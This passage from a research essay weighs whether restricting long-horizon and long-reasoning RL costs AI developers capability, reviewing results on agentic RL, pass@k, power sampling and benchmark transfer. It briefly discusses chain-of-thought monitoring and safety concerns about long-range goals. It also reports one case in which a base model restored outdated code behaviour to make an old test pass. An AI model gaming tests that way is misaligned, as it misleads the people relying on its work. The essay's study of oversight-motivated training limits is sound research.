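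Few people defend this view in full. Zhu and colleagues come closest. They conclude from their experiments that agentic RL doesn't improve every step, and that its benefits appear mostly after errors and late in long attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes the related claim that when simple tasks become longer, models fail because they make mistakes carrying out the steps, rather than because they can't reason. In its tests, which give models the plan and the knowledge they need, larger models execute many more turns correctly. This suggests that a developer might get some persistence from scale instead of from training on long episodes.

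Other results fit the intermediate view only in part. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 attempts by an agent after SFT with 100 by the same agent after further RL. As the view predicts, RL made the agent better at recovering from errors and checking its own work. But the agent also switched to more specialised tools, with general shell commands falling from 22.6% to 13.9% of its calls. Picking a suitable tool looks more like good judgement than persistence. Recovering from errors was still the agent's weakest skill after RL, and *OpenForgeRL* suggests that improving it further may take dedicated data or training methods. If so, a restricted developer might be able to use some of these too.

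*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained agents with supervision horizons from 4K to 16K. On five tasks with eight trials each, the pass rate rose from 50% at the shortest horizon to 80% at the longest, with a dip in between. On a larger set of 36 tasks, successes in which the agent hit an error and repaired it rose from 27 to 42. Successes in which it anticipated a problem and avoided it also rose, from 42 to 54, which persistence alone doesn't explain.

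The clearest evidence against the view comes from a much more artificial setting. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games where the best decision can be calculated exactly. Before RL, the models hedged between options, imitating the games they had learned from. RL with a final reward improved their judgement: they switched more often where switching was the better choice and less often where it wasn't, which sometimes meant giving up sooner. RL could do this only where the model already tried the right action often enough for some attempts to succeed. The result shows the effect of rewarding outcomes, but it doesn't show that the episodes must be long.

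Researchers need to compare models in the same situation to separate judgement from persistence. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) explains that ordinary tests can't do this because two models given the same task soon take different actions and so face different situations. An agent may score better because it reaches more promising situations or because it acts better once there. Handing one model's unfinished attempt to the other can help distinguish these two explanations.

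### The same prediction from two motives

Other researchers train on short episodes because long ones make training expensive and unstable. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) finds that longer tasks make training less stable even when the decisions in them are no harder, and that models trained at shorter horizons generalise better to longer versions of the tasks. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) limits a small model's agentic RL to fairly easy tasks with short episodes, because these gave steadier training and larger gains than harder or longer ones. *IterResearch* (2025) trains research agents on at most 32 rounds and claims that they can continue far beyond that, because they work from an updated report instead of a growing history.

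Not everyone with this motive expects short training to be enough by itself. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) calls RL on long attempts prohibitively expensive, but argues that a model rewarded only for finishing within a short limit learns to stop too early. It therefore also changes how the model generates text, so that long reasoning stays similar to what the model saw in training. *KLong* (2026), which deals with tasks that can take more than 12 hours, starts training with a short time limit and raises it in stages.

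The two groups would part ways if long training became cheap. Researchers who care about cost would then use it, while those who care about safety would still want to avoid it. Until then, both need the same thing to be true. Train two copies of one model with equal compute, the first on episodes of at most L steps and the second on episodes as long as the hardest test tasks. Then test both on tasks of L steps, 4L steps and 16L steps. If short training can keep up, the first copy's success rate should stay within a small margin of the second's at every length. The intermediate view and the case for long-horizon RL predict different patterns:

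| View | Gap on short tasks | Gap on long tasks, model working alone | Gap on long tasks, person correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training can keep up | Little or none | Small at every length | Small |
| Long training adds only persistence | Little or none | Grows with length | Small |
| Frontier capability needs long-horizon RL | Possibly some | Grows with length | Still large |

The short-trained copy should be allowed to use summaries, tools and any other help at test time, since the restrictions apply only to training. Researchers should also decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, because a developer might lose its customers over a five-point gap that might not matter to a safety researcher.

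A good result for short episodes would not show that training under the moderate restriction can keep up. An agent that gets one reward for a whole 32-round episode has trained on a short episode, but its reward covers a whole task, and the restriction forbids agentic RL of that kind. Testing Carlsmith's proposal requires a separate comparison in which one copy of the agent is rewarded one step at a time.

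## Whether hard short problems require training on long chains of reasoning

Under the strict restriction, a developer could use RL on short answers but not on long written reasoning. The loss in capability would be clearest on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, which fit in a paragraph and have answers that a program can check. A developer that falls far behind on these will probably struggle with long tasks too, because long tasks contain hard short problems.

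### The record from 2024 and early 2025

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by RL to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74.4% of problems on a single try, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The gain was far smaller on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 88.0% to 92.3%. OpenAI found that o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more thinking time. But the two models may differ in more than their RL, and OpenAI mostly tested o1 at its maximum thinking time.

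DeepSeek's R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek ran RL directly on a base model and tracked its score throughout. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. An early summary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), reports a single-attempt score of 71.0%, so DeepSeek apparently revised the figure later. The model's answers also grew much longer during training, although the reward included no term for length.

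Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the limit on each attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. This is some evidence that long episodes matter in themselves, but the jump could have come either from learning on longer attempts or just from having more room to write.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows what scale could do without training on long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes the model as an advance in unsupervised learning (roughly, pretraining) and treats reasoning as a separate way to improve models. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI used a huge amount of computation and did not fine-tune the model to reason by writing out a chain of thought. Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released* gives the model's scores on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table combines these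 scores with OpenAI's figures for o1 and GPT-4o.

| Model | Long-reasoning RL | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 9.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36.7% | 71.4% |
| o1 | Yes | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 87.3% | 79.7% |

GPT-4.5 scored about 70% of the way from GPT-4o to o3-mini on the science questions, but only about 35% of the way on the mathematics exam. Scale seems to substitute fairly well for training on long chains of reasoning when questions depend heavily on knowledge, but poorly when they take many steps to work out. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 beat o3-mini on its high reasoning setting on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a set of programming challenges. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On GPT-4.5* that the model's risk ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy were low, while the reasoning models had been rated medium.

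GPT-4.5 may not fully meet the strict restriction either. OpenAI said it trained the model partly on data derived from smaller models, and SiliconANGLE takes this as a hint that reasoning models such as o3 wrote some of that data. If so, a developer without such data might have built a weaker model.

*Introducing o3 and o4-mini* says that OpenAI increased both RL compute and thinking time by another factor of ten for o3 and still saw clear gains. It also says that o3 outperformed o1 at the same cost and speed, so the improvement didn't come only from longer thinking.

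### New ability, or better odds

Hardly anyone disputes these scores, but researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. A restricted developer has a better chance if the base model already has the ability, because another method may bring it out.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

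pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time therefore solves it at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides the reward. The RL-trained versions did better on single tries, but as k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its RL-trained version. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find good lines of reasoning more often, but adds no new ones and loses some of the rarer ones.

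When k is high, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model gave sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 very hard problems it had answered correctly. The RL-trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model gave sound reasoning for five of six problems, excluding an ambiguous one, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result.

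*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller model. It examined 29 school problems that the model got right after RL but that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token. With random sampling, the base model solved them 23.5% of the time, and it solved each one at least once within 64 samples. Short RL mostly taught the model to format its work properly, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

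The opposing evidence comes mostly from longer or better-targeted training. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain on single tries comes with worse performance at high k, where k is the number of tries the model gets. But it also describes work on prolonged RL (ProRL) by Liu and colleagues, who argue that if RL goes on long enough, the model can solve problems its base model could not, and stays ahead of the base model as k rises.

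*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers an explanation for why studies disagree. In an ordinary training run, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others that the base model could solve. The total number solved can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight training attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems it already solved more often tended to lower pass@256. A problem with eight failures may still be within the model's ability, since a model with a 2% success rate fails all eight attempts 85% of the time.

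The two camps may disagree less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound over a chain of reasoning, much as they do over a long task. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right 70% of the time. It completes the proof in 0.08% of attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the proof in 36% of attempts. RL has then made a problem that was out of practical reach fairly easy, without adding any new kind of step.

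RL did not teach models a missing reasoning strategy in *Select and Improve* (2026), which fine-tuned them on artificial problems that they could work forwards from the start or backwards from the goal. Models that had seen only one strategy stopped improving under RL at about 50 or 60% on harder problems. A model that had seen both did better because RL taught it which one to use on each problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) traces this limit to the lack of any learning signal from problems on which every attempt fails. Its proposed remedy is to choose the order of the problems.

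Most of this evidence comes from small models and RL runs far smaller than o3's. Yue and colleagues suggest that more RL, or RL on many-turn interaction with an environment, might add what current RLVR doesn't. Zhu and colleagues find that agents trained that way stay ahead at high k.

### Picking out the right answer

A restricted developer needs correct answers at an affordable cost, whether or not this dispute is settled. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a hundred attempts will contain two correct answers on average. But if the developer can't tell which ones are correct and picks an attempt at random, the chance of success is still 2%. Majority voting doesn't help if the model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, because that answer will usually get more votes than the correct one.

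With a perfect checker, the developer gets the full 87%. A slightly imperfect checker loses much of the benefit. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, about five will pass along with the two right ones, and a random choice among them will be right only 29% of the time. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure: when a learned scoring model picks the best of many candidates, adding more can eventually make the result worse, because some get high scores only through the model's errors.

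OpenAI's results for o1 show how much depends on selection. Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, but raised o1's from 74.4% to 83.3%. Using a learned scorer to choose among 1,000 answers brought o1 to 93%. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 scored 213 points when OpenAI's selection method chose the 50 programs it could submit per problem. Submitting candidates at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI also tried allowing 10,000 submissions per problem, which let the contest's own tests select the programs, and the model scored 362 points, above the gold medal threshold.

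Repeated sampling can replace some long-reasoning RL where answers can be checked quickly and reliably, as with formal proofs or programs that have very good tests. A restricted developer might even have a slight advantage when sampling a very large number of attempts per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that RL can destroy a model's ability to occasionally solve some problems, which are the ones where repeated attempts help most. But 100 attempts use 100 times as much compute as one, and most questions people ask have no quick, reliable check.

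### Sampling from the base model without a checker

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) try to get the benefit of RL from the model's own probabilities, without training or a checker. If RL mostly makes a model's already likely answers more likely, a different way of sampling might do the same. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, α, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. They use α = 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

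Karan and Du's method sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, whereas the common practice of sampling at low temperature sharpens each token's probabilities one at a time. For example, suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low temperature squares the total probability of each opening, so it favours the second (0.6² = 0.36) over the first (0.4² = 0.16). Karan and Du's method squares the probability of each answer before adding them up, so it favours the first (0.4² = 0.16) over the second (3 × 0.2² = 0.12), and the first leads to the most probable answer. The method therefore avoids openings that are probable overall but have no highly probable continuation.

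Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible answer, so they approximate. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The sampler then picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything from there, and decides whether to keep the new version mainly by how probable it is compared with the old one. It does this ten times and moves on to the next block. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming problems (HumanEval) and GPQA:

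| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The sampler comes close to RL on mathematics, the subject of the RL training, and does better than RL on programming, which the training did not cover. However, sampling at low temperature alone gives more than three quarters of the sampler's gain on MATH500. The RL baseline was also weak for at least one model, as GRPO cut Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

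A more serious limit is that the comparison uses RL on short answers, which the strict restriction allows anyway. The Qwen model's answers on MATH500 averaged 600 tokens before GRPO and 671 after. Karan and Du have shown that sampling can nearly match this kind of RL on small models, but not that it can match R1-Zero.

It would also be much more expensive for long reasoning. The sampler generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling when answers average 679 tokens. By Karan and Du's formula, the multiplier is

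(rewrites per block × answer length) ÷ (4 × block length)

so it grows with the length of the answer. With the same settings, an answer of 32,768 tokens would cost more than 400 times as much. Larger blocks would reduce this, but Karan and Du note that they need more rewrites to work well.

Later work has made the method more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting the delay by a factor of more than ten. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates many candidates in parallel and matches or beats the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains the model to imitate its own sharpened output. On 250 MATH500 problems, choosing among 16 candidates raised the score by 12.4 points, and the trained model gained 11.6 points with a single answer.

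In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that the theory behind power sampling explains its gains. They show that these samplers don't reach their target distribution on a realistic compute budget. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 70.6%, while a much simpler method that keeps and copies the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens scored 70.0%. When they trained the same base model to match the target more faithfully, it collapsed into answers that were far too short, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. This suggests that aiming for this target is a poor way to get long reasoning.

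### The comparison in 2026

Current models give only indirect evidence. When GPT-6 Astra answers without writing any reasoning, its 50% time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, while similar models that can reason and use tools reportedly handle tasks that would take a person about a working week. Much of a current model's ability evidently depends on being able to write and act at length, although some of the gap comes from tools rather than reasoning, and the two estimates use different tasks.

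Turning off a model's reasoning does not undo its training. Astra has the same parameters with or without reasoning, and long-reasoning RL probably improved some of the judgements it makes in a single step. Astra without reasoning would then score higher than a model trained under the strict restriction. It could also score lower, because a model that has learned to rely on written reasoning may do worse without it than one trained to answer directly. Scores at low reasoning effort have the same problem. Comparing different developers' models doesn't isolate the effect of the RL either, because, as Hariri and colleagues note, two reasoning models usually differ in several ways at once, including their training data and the amount of computation they use.

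A strong recent model trained without long-reasoning RL would be more informative. Among the public 2026 recipes, the two smaller K2-Horizon models come closest, but they were trained on examples generated by models that had been trained with long-reasoning RL.

Base models are also becoming a less reliable guide to what models can do without RL. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a "reasoning stage" in the training of a base model and finds pass@k especially informative after it. The same kind of test suits two other recent base models, Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which can solve hard problems without worked examples in the prompt, though perhaps rarely. If developers fill such stages with reasoning written by RL-trained models, a base model's success at high k may be partly due to the RL used to train those models.

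The strict restriction therefore looks hard to keep for a developer that has to compete on hard short problems. Results from GPT-4.5 and R1-Zero suggest that the developer's models would do much worse on mathematics, and sampling methods have recovered only about as much as short-answer RL adds. The loss would be smaller for a developer that has reliable checkers or can train on another model's reasoning.

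### Does long private reasoning count as long-horizon training?

Much depends on whether a restriction on long-horizon training should cover long-reasoning RL at all.

Training on long chains of reasoning can be counted as long-horizon reinforcement learning because the only reward comes at the end, so the optimisation horizon covers every token of the reasoning and nobody approves the steps along the way. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches because doing so led to correct answers later. Anyone who wants to restrict training so that people can judge each step has reason to object to this kind of training.

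*R-HORIZON* (2025) treats long single answers as long-horizon reasoning. Its method links mathematics problems so that the model needs the answer to one before it can solve the next. As in an agentic task, an early mistake ruins everything after it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs, with a reward only for the last answer, scored 34.1% on pairs of AIME problems, compared with 16.7% for the same model trained on separate problems. Training on linked pairs also raised its score on single AIME problems from 57.9% to 65.4%, although training on a mixture of longer and shorter chains gave no such gain.

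One argument against counting training on long chains of reasoning as long-horizon agentic training is that the model can't change a file, spend money or see the result of an action before it gives its answer. An episode usually lasts minutes and the reward depends on whether the answer is right, so the training puts little direct pressure on the model to optimize for distant outcomes. People may also be able to read the reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, it argued that a chain of thought could help people monitor a model if it is honest and legible, and that developers should avoid training the chain of thought to look acceptable.

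R-HORIZON's tests also suggest that reasoning at length about one problem is a different skill from keeping a long task on course. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single AIME 2025 problems but completed only 24.6% of chains of five. If chained problems were no harder than single ones, it would be expected to complete about 51% of the chains. Models tended to re-examine the problem they were working on and miss mistakes in earlier problems.

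Carlsmith worries about goals that extend far into the future. For that concern, the time a task covers and its contact with the world matter more than the number of tokens, so the case against counting long reasoning as long-horizon training seems stronger. But long private reasoning does count for someone who mainly wants humans to be able to judge every step, and the lack of tools is only partly reassuring.

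If training on long chains of reasoning counts as long-horizon training, a ban on long-horizon training is the strict restriction, and the developer gives up the kind of training that raised R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9%. If it doesn't count, the ban is the moderate restriction and the developer keeps that training, so any remaining disadvantage must come from the lack of whole-task agentic RL.

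A rule could also set a limit between the two, say 8,000 tokens per attempt. R1-Zero improved when DeepSeek raised its limit, so a cap would probably reduce performance, but the model was already doing well under the earlier limit of 32,768 tokens. The effect of a much tighter cap is unclear.

Any rule against RL on long chains of reasoning would also have to address supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers. A developer could sample a base model 100 times on each problem, keep the long, correct answers, and fine-tune the model on them. This might not be called RL, but like RL, it makes successful long reasoning more likely. If the rule allowed it, developers could still do much of the training the rule was meant to stop.

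## Whether training on long agentic tasks improves performance on short ones

A developer under the moderate restriction can still train directly for hard short problems but can't use agentic RL on whole tasks. If training on long tasks also makes a model better at short ones, this developer falls behind on both. If it doesn't, the developer falls behind only on long tasks and could still have the best model for mathematics or science questions.

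Training on long agentic tasks could plausibly improve performance on short ones, because a model that sees what happens when thousands of its own programs run might learn to write better first drafts. It could also plausibly fail to help, because training does little to reward a correct first draft when the model can always try again.

### Comparing two models in the same situation

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They trained the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in four environments. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid to reach a goal in up to 70 moves. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the test results and revises, up to ten times. In BFCL, it calls software functions over up to 24 turns, and in InterCode-SQL, it queries a database over up to ten. The main runs used GRPO and rewarded only the final result.

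To compare the two models' decisions directly, the researchers took situations from the middle of past attempts, half from the base model and half from the RL-trained one, and had each model choose its next action 16 times. They did this with Qwen3-4B in the two environments where they could score a single action reliably. For FrozenLake they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. For DeepCoder-MT they ran the program and counted the tests it passed.

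The RL-trained model chose a better action than the base model in only 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones. It finished more tasks, even though its actions were on average no better than the base model's and perhaps slightly worse.

The RL-trained model's advantage appeared after mistakes. To create mistakes, the researchers made a random FrozenLake move that led away from the goal, or had a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. The RL-trained model then chose better than the base model in 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT situations and 65.7% of FrozenLake ones. When both models continued to the end, the RL-trained model completed 38.5% of the damaged programs and the base model 22.9%. Zhu and colleagues call these artificial errors proxies, but they found the same pattern with real errors. Given 191 unfinished BFCL attempts that contained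 a failed tool call, the RL-trained model corrected the call on its next action 41.4% of the time and the base model 27.2%.

The scoring may exaggerate how poorly the RL-trained model chooses in ordinary situations. The FrozenLake measure discounts the goal by 5% per move, so a harmless detour of two moves lowers the score by about 10%, whereas the training reward did not depend on how long the model took. In DeepCoder-MT, submitting a rough draft to see which tests fail can be a sensible first move for a model with nine submissions left. RL may have taught the model a strategy that suits tasks with many turns, but that strategy does make it worse at answering in a single turn.

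### What happens when turns run short

Zhu and colleagues also varied how many turns the models could take at test time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts. "Varied RL" is a second training method, explained below.

| Environment | Base, quarter of turns | RL, quarter | Varied RL, quarter | Base, all turns | RL, all | Varied RL, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
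| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

The RL-trained model beat the base model in all four environments when given the full number of turns. With a quarter as many turns, it did slightly worse than the base model in three environments and tied in the fourth. Some tasks can't be completed in so few turns, but both models scored well below the maximum still achievable.

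DeepCoder-MT with two or three submissions is this study's closest match to a hard short problem, because a good enough programmer could solve every task with one submission. The larger model's score on it fell from 42.8% to 31.5% after agentic RL.

The loss came from always training with plenty of turns, and it was avoidable. A method called BudgetMix set a random turn limit for each training task, between a tenth of the usual number and the full number, and told the model the limit. The resulting models beat the base models at every limit and lost no performance when they had all their turns.

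BudgetMix also shows that agentic RL can help a little on nearly single-shot programming. It raised the DeepCoder-MT score by about 4 points for the smaller model and 3 for the larger with a quarter of the turns, compared with about 13 and 10 points with all the turns. A developer under the moderate restriction might get the smaller gain by running RL on single programs scored by tests instead, but the study doesn't compare the two methods.

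### Why extra attempts don't let the base model catch up

Yue and colleagues found that on tasks that call for a single answer, a base model given enough attempts catches up with its RL-trained version, though others dispute how general this is. But Zhu and colleagues found that on agentic tasks, the RL-trained model stayed ahead as the number of attempts rose to 128. This also held for two other RL algorithms, two other model families and Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks.

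They looked for an explanation in the probabilities the models assign to each other's output. On Terminal-Bench, they measured how unlikely each action was under the base model, using the negative log of its probability. The average was 12.20 for the RL-trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, with a lot of overlap. Most of the actions the RL-trained model takes at any one turn are therefore ones the base model might have taken too.

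Whole attempts differ much more. For each attempt, they added up the difference between the two models over all its turns:

total = Σ [log P(response under the RL-trained model) − log P(response under the base model)]

A total of zero means that both models were equally likely to produce the attempt. The total reached about 228 for successful attempts by the RL-trained model and about 26 for those by the base model. Terminal-Bench attempts could have at most 50 turns here, and a total of 228 over 50 turns means that the base model was, on average, roughly 100 times less likely than the RL-trained model to write each response.

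These totals include the model's written reasoning, while the figures of 12.20 and 10.25 cover only its actions, so part of the gap may come from a new style of reasoning that leads to the same actions. Part may also arise because a model tends to assign higher probability to its own output than another model does. Zhu and colleagues partly ruled out length as the cause, since the gap remained when they compared attempts of similar length. They offer the analysis only as a possible explanation.

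For example, suppose five things go wrong during a task, and the base model repairs each one 20% of the time. It can make any one of the repairs, but it makes all five in only 0.03% of attempts, so it has only a 4% chance of finishing the task at least once in 128 attempts. If RL raises the repair rate to 60%, the model finishes 8% of attempts and is almost certain to finish at least once in 128.

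Compounding affects long chains of reasoning too, so it may not fully explain why agents behave differently. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* that tools matter because they bring in information from outside the model. They trained small models to solve problems with a code interpreter. With two of their training recipes, both the average score on AIME problems and the chance of success within 32 attempts rose by more than ten points. A third recipe, which more tightly limited how far the model could move from its starting point, still produced the usual trade-off between the two measures, so the training recipe matters as well as the tools.

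Zhu and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 350 times that size. Larger models may already recover well from mistakes before any agentic RL, in which case the training might mainly improve something else.

### Office tasks that improved software skills

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) found broader effects in a larger model in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks involving things like spreadsheets, calendars and file systems. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 turns. Some tasks used a command line, but none was software engineering.

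The model nevertheless improved on software benchmarks. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can resolve issues in real code repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2 it rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Scores on three tool-use benchmarks also rose by 3.5 to 9.6 points.

The model's working habits also changed. Across 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from about 416 to 112. One task required a change in how a program handled certain characters, but an old test still checked for the earlier behaviour. The base model restored the earlier behaviour to pass the test, while the trained model identified the test as out of date. This looks like better judgement as well as better persistence, which is more than Zhu's small models gained from ordinary agentic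 RL.

Agentic RL may not account for all of the improvement. The base model rarely solved the office tasks, so Mehta and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model. They didn't test this stage's effect separately, and the model could have learned its better habits by copying those attempts. The RL reward also guaranteed up to 0.40 out of 1 to low-scoring attempts that made several tool calls, used a variety of tools and ended normally. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model becoming more likely to attempt tasks and finish them, although the reward didn't directly encourage testing. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that they ran the full training only once and have no confidence intervals.

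Mehta and colleagues test transfer from one subject to another, and all five of their benchmarks consist largely of agentic work. The closest to a short test is the single-turn part of BFCL-V4, where scores rose 2.6 points on requests from real users and fell slightly on curated ones. The study reports no results on competition mathematics or science questions, so it supports the view that agentic training teaches general working habits but does not show that it improves short answers to hard questions.

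### Two versions of DeepSeek's Flash model

Comparisons between successive versions of a model are weaker evidence, because developers change many things at once, but they do include tests of short problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a gain over V4-Flash of about 20 points on DeepSWE, an agentic coding test, and of one point on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions.

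A ceiling could explain part of the difference. V4-Flash already scored 89.9% on GPQA Diamond, and the best model in DeepSeek's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.1%. V4.1-Flash could therefore have gained only about four points before matching the best. The share of the older model's failures that the new one eliminated allows for this, at least roughly:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Failures eliminated |
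|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (agentic) | 82.7% | 90.6% | 46% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (agentic) | 54.4% | 74.2% | 43% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.5% | 63.9% | 26% |
| MathArena Apex (hard mathematics) | 58.6% | 65.6% | 17% |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.9% | 90.9% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools, text only | 37.8% | 39.1% | 2% |

The improvement was still much larger on the agentic tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 also started from a high score, and V4.1-Flash eliminated nearly half the failures. A ceiling also can't explain why V4.1-Flash barely improved on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, since Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 56.3% on the full exam. With tools, V4.1-Flash gained more than 12 points on the exam because it had become much better at looking up or calculating answers.

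Agentic RL was only one of the changes DeepSeek made. The new model has a new architecture and 552 billion parameters in its main network, up from 284 billion. DeepSeek also rebuilt the pretraining data, adding more recent code, and used over 40 teacher models in the final distillation. Before post-training, the new model scored 79.4% on HumanEval's short programming problems, compared with 69.5% for its predecessor at the same stage, so some of the agentic gain probably came from the stronger base model.

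*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits better post-training data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains", but doesn't test the changes one at a time. It shows scores on agentic coding tests rising as RL continues, but gives no such curves for GPQA or mathematics, so it's unclear whether the same training improved performance on short problems. DeepSeek also trains on single-answer reasoning, so the seven-point gain in mathematics may have nothing to do with agentic training.

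The comparison makes it unlikely that agentic training greatly improves unaided answers to hard questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam. The score on that exam without tools barely moved, although most of these changes should have helped with such questions or made no difference. If agentic training did have a large benefit, something else must have cancelled it. But the exam depends heavily on knowledge, which DeepSeek says comes mostly from pretraining. It is still quite possible that agentic training improves mathematics scores by a few points.

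### Why comparing frontier models doesn't settle it

Models that do well on agentic benchmarks usually do well on short problems too. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks and found a median of 0.68 for pairs from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 for pairs from the same category. These correlations alone don't show that agentic training helps with everything.

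Every leading model has had both long-reasoning RL and agentic RL, so a high correlation between agentic and short-task scores doesn't show whether agentic training improves performance on short tasks. Suppose agentic training improves only agentic scores and reasoning training improves only short-task scores. If developers spend more on both every year, newer models will still beat older ones on both kinds of task, and the scores will be highly correlated. Larger models and better pretraining data raise the correlation further, whether or not agentic training helps with short tasks. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

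Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tried to separate the types of skill using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation. The first component was large and looked like general capability. The second, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, was of borderline statistical significance. The analysis summed it up as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics too.

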